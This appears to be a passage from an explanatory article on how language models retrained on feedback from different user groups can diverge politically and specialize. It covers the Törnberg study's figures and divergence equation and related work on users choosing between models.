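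The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. Some of this could be random variation, because the study had no pairs trained separately on the same mix of users. But in all five runs for each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. Gentler training reduced the figures for Qwen and Mistral to 3.1 and 3.8 per cent.

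Pooling the feedback nearly removed the difference. In a smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions with separate feedback, 16.9 per cent when half of it came from the whole population, and 3.8 per cent when all of it did. Each figure comes from a single run.

Differences between models can then influence which one people choose. In a related experiment with 1,884 Americans, political identity predicted the choice of AI system even when participants were paid for accuracy. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two effects in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Users tend to choose a model close to their own politics, and each model moves towards its audience's average position while a penalty pulls it back to the centre. For small differences between models, their equations imply that the differences grow if approximately

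$$c\,m\,\frac{\eta}{\eta+\lambda}>1.$$

Here *c* is how strongly users respond to political fit, *m* is their average distance from the centre, η is the pull of the audience and λ is the pull back to the centre. The left side corresponds to *b* in the two-wordings example. It is about 1.4 in the main simulation, so the models separate. With a stronger pull to the centre, it is about 0.8 and the initial differences shrink.

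With the main simulation's other settings, the threshold for *c* is about 2.9. The experiment on people's choices is compatible with values of *c* from about 1 to 4, depending on how different the models seem to users, so it doesn't show whether real users are above the threshold. Törnberg and colleagues also haven't tested whether people would notice the differences their training produced and switch models because of them.

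People probably choose an autocomplete system more for its price or speed, or because their employer pays for it, than for the wordings it suggests. That makes self-reinforcing divergence less likely, but the models can still diverge. If data scientists prefer one editor and web developers another, the private logs will differ even if nobody switches.

Such specialization can serve users well. In the example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a single model ended up serving only the people who always write A, but two models could serve both groups. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses users who move to the service that suits them while each service retrains on its current users. At every stable equilibrium, each group uses a single service, and several services lead to better outcomes than one.

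Each model may do badly for people outside its audience. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that gradient updates can lead competing models to overspecialize in this way. A programmer who changes jobs and has to use the new employer's assistant would then get worse suggestions than a model trained on everyone's data would give. The paper's remedy is for models to learn by probing their rivals. That would help newcomers, but it would also give one model's errors another way into its rivals' training data.
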